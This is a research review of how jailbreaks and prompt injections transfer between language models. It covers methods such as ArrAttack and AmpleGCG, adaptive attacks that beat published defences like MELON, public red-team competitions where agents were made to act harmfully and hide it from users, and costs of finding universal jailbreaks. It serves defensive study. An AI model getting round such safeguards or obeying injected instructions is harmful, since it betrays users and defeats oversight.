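Among studies of text jailbreaks, *One Model Transfer to All* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring both whether prompts survive defences and whether they transfer across models. Li, Liu and colleagues designed a method, ArrAttack, to produce prompts that get past defences, and also tested those prompts on models that weren't used to make them. ArrAttack matched or beat rival methods on nearly all of these tests. But its prompts are also easier to read than theirs, and that alone might explain both the survival and the transfer.

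### Prompts made to pass defences

The researchers protected three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco, with each of six defences in turn, including paraphrasing and the smoothing defence SmoothLLM. With a small model as the judge, ArrAttack succeeded 57.7% of the time on average over the 18 combinations, compared with 34.0% for the best rival, AutoDAN-HGA. With GPT-4 as the judge, ArrAttack's average drops to 42.8% and the best rival is ReNeLLM at 32.4%, so the lead shrinks from 24 percentage points to 10.

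The transfer test applied 50 prompts from each method, all successful on Llama 2, to three other models without changing them. The table also lists the perplexity of each method's prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it is low for ordinary sentences and high for gibberish.

| Method | Llama 2 without a defence | Llama 2, average over six defences | Perplexity | Transfer to Vicuna-13B | Transfer to GPT-4 | Transfer to Claude 3 |
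| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ArrAttack | 93.9% | 49.6% | 64 | 84% | 74% | 40% |
| ReNeLLM | 51.0% | 21.3% | 89 | 76% | 74% | 8% |
| AutoDAN-HGA | 27.6% | 13.3% | 242 | 78% | 66% | 0% |
| AmpleGCG | 88.3% | 3.1% | 2,554 | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The methods that did better against defences also transferred better, with one small exception on Vicuna-13B. Success on the undefended source model doesn't explain this, because AmpleGCG came second there and hardly transferred. Readability could also explain the pattern, because ranking the four methods by perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by success against defences. AmpleGCG produces meaningless suffixes like those of GCG, while the other three produce text closer to ordinary language, which may help a jailbreak both survive changes and transfer. Four methods are too few to tell whether robustness or readability matters more.

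Selection may also contribute to the transfer rates. ArrAttack could write up to 200 prompts for each request until one worked on Llama 2, and the transfer test used only the prompts that worked. The transfer rates also have no baseline for bare requests, which can matter a good deal because Llama 2 answered only 0.5% of them, while Guanaco answered 23%.

Another of their comparisons better separates robustness from readability. They tested versions of the method with and without robustness taken into account on 12 defended combinations. Taking it into account raised average success from 31.3% to 51.9%, although it slightly lowered success without a defence on all three models and made the prompts slightly less fluent. Greater success on undefended models and better wording therefore don't explain the gain. But they didn't try either version's prompts on other models, so the comparison shows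 only that robustness against one defence can carry over to other defences.

### Adaptive attacks on defences that looked strong

A defence that stops every known jailbreak prompt can still fail against an attacker who studies it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with whichever of several automated methods they thought most likely to work, and also ran a contest with more than 500 people. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes similar failures among defences that monitor a model's internal representations, and concludes that tests without adaptive attacks overestimate robustness.

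Many of these tests concern prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The victim is different, but researchers search for and test both kinds of attack in much the same way.

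For defences that only add instructions to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that succeeded with and without them. That counts against the idea that defences push attackers towards more general exploits, but these defences barely hindered attackers. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an automated search succeeded on every task without a defence and on 95% to 99% with one, and typically needed 13 or 14 attempts either way. The study didn't test whether attacks that beat one defence also work on other models.

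Other defences led to more specialised attacks. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time on a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. On one Llama model, the automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without any details of how it worked. With full details, the search succeeded 95% of the time, because it found attacks that relied on how MELON's second run works. Such a trick is useless against a system without MELON. In the image experiments of *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacks made through a weak purifier were similarly specialised.

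### Reusing a prompt and reusing a method

Papers use "transfer" both for a finished prompt that works on another model and for a method that an attacker can rerun against another model. Li and colleagues tested both. AmpleGCG's finished prompts almost never transferred, but its generator succeeded on 90% of requests to GPT-3.5 when it could write new suffixes, with up to 25 attempts per request. GPT-3.5 wasn't among the targets for the finished prompts.

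Two papers from 2026 also report that attack methods transfer between models. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) trained programs to choose attack strategies against a Llama 3 model, then used the programs against a Mistral model without retraining. They were 86% to 98% as successful as programs trained on Mistral. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write prompt injections and found that it could also attack models it hadn't trained on. In comparison, a fixed, widely known injection text scored 0% on all but one target, where it scored 3.6%. Since the trained attacker can write a different text for every target, its success doesn't show that any single prompt transfers.

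The same distinction applies to deployed safeguards. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute beat the classifiers that screen for biological misuse in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, using a separate automated run for each. One run cost about $330 and took 660,000 queries, and the other cost $210 and took 800,000. That many flagged queries would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. They say the attacks transfer to new harmful questions, which this report calls universality.

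In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them. They expected exact copies to work poorly because companies block widely circulated prompts. They argue that "what transfers is the underlying mechanism", which they give as a reason for their design but did not test.

Whether attackers can reuse a prompt or only a method affects whether a defence makes other systems less safe. If a defence forces attackers to find a prompt that also works elsewhere, they can use it on other systems with almost no extra work, whereas reusing a method requires a new search on every model.

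### Attacks on the hardest models usually beat easier ones

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions with the UK AI Security Institute in which people win money for breaking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one from March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and more than 60,000 of those attempts succeeded. The organisers then took up to five good attacks for each combination of model and task and tried them on 19 models. Attacks that beat more robust models tended to beat less robust ones too. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same company.

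Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep it from telling the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others.

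| Attacks that had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% or more when rerun | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | more than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks which overcome strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models often rely on simpler strategies. They also found a group of 63 nearly identical texts, all from one participant, that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

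Smaller studies found the same asymmetry. In *TreeTeaming* (2026), which attacked models that accept images, jailbreaks made for GPT-4o worked about 98% of the time on two weaker models, while jailbreaks made for those models worked on GPT-4o 19% and 29% of the time. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), prompts found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded on an 8-billion-parameter model within four tries for 92% of requests, but transferred much less well to a 120-billion-parameter model.

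The asymmetry doesn't always hold, however. *TreeTeaming* reports that some earlier attacks failed on weaker models because they required visual skills, such as restoring a damaged image, that those models lacked.

In FAR.AI's tests of July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on four deployed models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one dangerous field, such as biology or cyberattacks. Of 500 jailbreaks that experts had put together, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two weak models. None were universal on the strong models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so hundreds of jailbreaks that worked reliably on weak models didn't work reliably on strong ones. The tests can't show whether jailbreaks that beat the strong models would also beat the weak ones, because the researchers found no universal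 jailbreaks for the strong models.

### Selection alone could produce the pattern

Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 10, and an attack works whenever its strength exceeds a model's resistance. If models A, B and C have resistances of 4, 6 and 9, then 600 attacks work on A, 400 on B and 100 on C. Every attack that beats C also beats A and B, but only one in six of those that beat A also beats C. This is the pattern from the competitions, even though the attacks that beat C are just the strongest ones and don't exploit a special kind of weakness.

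Now suppose A's developer adds a defence that raises A's resistance to 9. The share of attacks beating A that also beat B rises from 67% to 100%, but the number that beat both models falls from 400 to 100. As in the earlier example of strong and weak attacks, the defence has only filtered out the weaker ones.

Real attacks don't fit a single scale this neatly. In the later competition, attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models only 44% to 81% of the time. But the researchers ran each attack only once per model, and attacks often failed when repeated even on the model they had originally beaten. Chance could therefore explain many of the failures on other models.

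The competition's design could also have exaggerated the pattern. Participants could see an attack succeed on one model and then try it on another, so some of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 may already have worked on easier models. The scenarios also differed in difficulty. In the main rounds, participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and if those were easy for every model, attacks from them would seem to transfer well. Comparing attacks within the same scenario would remove this effect. The 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in the transfer test may not be independent either, since a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes.

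None of this rules out the explanation that Dziemian and colleagues prefer. To test whether a defence leads people to find more general attacks, researchers would need similar attackers to work on the same model with and without it, then try both sets of attacks on other models. Nasr and colleagues ran such paired contests but don't report trying the attacks on other models. Their pairs may also not have been well matched. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, attackers succeeded 43.7% of the time against one defence and 28.8% without it, perhaps because those facing the defence were different people or had more practice.

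### Do defences lead to worse exploits?

The concern is that an attacker who works hard to beat a well-defended system may end up with an attack that works on many others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns of correlated failures, in which one attack breaks many AI systems. The competition organisers seem to take this risk seriously. Along with their testing software, Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on Qwen, chosen because none had worked on any closed model. They shared the full set of attacks only with government institutes.

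One reply is that stronger defences leave fewer working attacks to reuse. At the competition's success rates, 1,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 yield about five successes, of which two to four would work on a given other model. The same number of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro yields about 85 successes, so even a 5% transfer rate would give about four attacks that work on the other model. Someone who wants to break a weak model therefore gains little from attacking a strong one first. The gap in success rates is large, although this comparison ignores differences in skill and effort between the people who attacked each model.

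Defences also make successful jailbreaks take more time or money to find. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. People spent about 3,700 hours attacking an early version of the classifiers that protect Claude, and found one fully universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs about $58 to find with their tools, while one for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Defences can also make a system worse at ordinary tasks. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a filter called PIGuard cut attack success on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71% and more than tripled the typical number of attempts per success, but it also cut the share of ordinary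 tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Attackers can also choose which system to attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its tests, argues that overall safety depends heavily on the weakest models within an attacker's reach. An exploit that beats Claude adds little danger to a model that hundreds of easy jailbreaks already beat. It matters most for other well-defended systems, where the competition results are more worrying because attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 worked at least 44% of the time even on the other robust models. However, the organisers had asked companies to switch off the extra filters that often protect deployed models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, and is also running a bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which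 could provide more realistic evidence.

If companies use different defences, an exploit that beats one is less likely to beat the rest. Rathbun and colleagues showed this for image classifiers, and Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, offers some evidence for language models. CounterSteer is a defence that adjusts how a model represents text returned by its tools, so that the model is less likely to treat it as instructions. Russinovich replayed 2,052 attacks based on successful entries from an earlier public contest, and none succeeded against CounterSteer, though some might have failed on the new models even without it. A new search aimed at the defence itself succeeded in 3 of 18 test cases, which again suggests that methods are easier to reuse than prompts.

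*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) says that a company can usually fix a jailbreak after learning of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. A jailbreak that works on many systems makes this problem worse, since every affected company needs to hear about it. Fixes also don't reach copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

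The replies make a good case that stronger defences reduce the total number of successful attacks, but they don't show that the remaining attacks are harmless to others. Having fewer successful attacks offers little protection if attackers widely share one that works reliably.

### Using transfer to small models as a warning

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (May 2026) uses transfer as a defence. If jailbreaks made for large models often work on tiny ones too, a company can run each prompt through a tiny model first and check for unsafe answers.

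The researchers tested the idea by having six small models, with 125 million to one billion parameters, answer 30,000 jailbreak prompts made for three large models. The small models answered each prompt several times. Ordinary prompts almost never produced an unsafe answer. Jailbreaks did so at rates that varied widely and were sometimes zero. The defence is useful as long as a jailbreak produces unsafe answers more often than an ordinary prompt does, even if it doesn't transfer reliably.

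In the safeguard, a small model drafts 20 answers to the user's prompt, and a guard model checks each draft together with the prompt. If the guard flags more than 15% of the drafts (at least four), the system refuses the request. Otherwise, the large model answers. The user never sees the drafts, so their quality doesn't matter.

Using the drafts cut the guard's failure rate by an average of 32% compared with giving it only the prompt. The cut was 57% for GCG suffixes but only 8% for AutoDAN, which writes more readable jailbreaks. The safeguard also did 17% better on average than a guard that waited for the large model's full answer. It caught attacks in 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the full answer could take more than five minutes.

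Results varied widely around the 17% average, with a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points. Since a failure rate can't fall by more than 100%, a spread that wide means the rate must have risen in some cases. The safeguard accepted 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as the guard alone, but these were general questions about writing, reasoning and knowledge. Harmless questions on sensitive topics, such as medicine or computer security, would be a harder test.

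It isn't clear how much of the signal comes from transfer. Very small models have weak safety training and may give unsafe answers to harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The researchers compared jailbreaks with ordinary prompts, not with the same harmful requests in plain form, so the results can't show how often the jailbreaks themselves transferred. This matters little to a company that wants to block both jailbreaks and plain harmful requests.

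An attacker who knew about the safeguard would want jailbreaks that work on the large model but not on the small one. The safeguard would therefore favour attacks that don't transfer, which is the opposite of the worry about other defences. The researchers think such attacks would be difficult to make, partly because the models split text into tokens differently. But *TreeTeaming* found that attacks requiring advanced skills can fail on weaker models, and a jailbreak of that kind might produce no unsafe drafts. Many defences have failed once attackers adapted to them, so this one needs to be tested by people who are trying to get past it.
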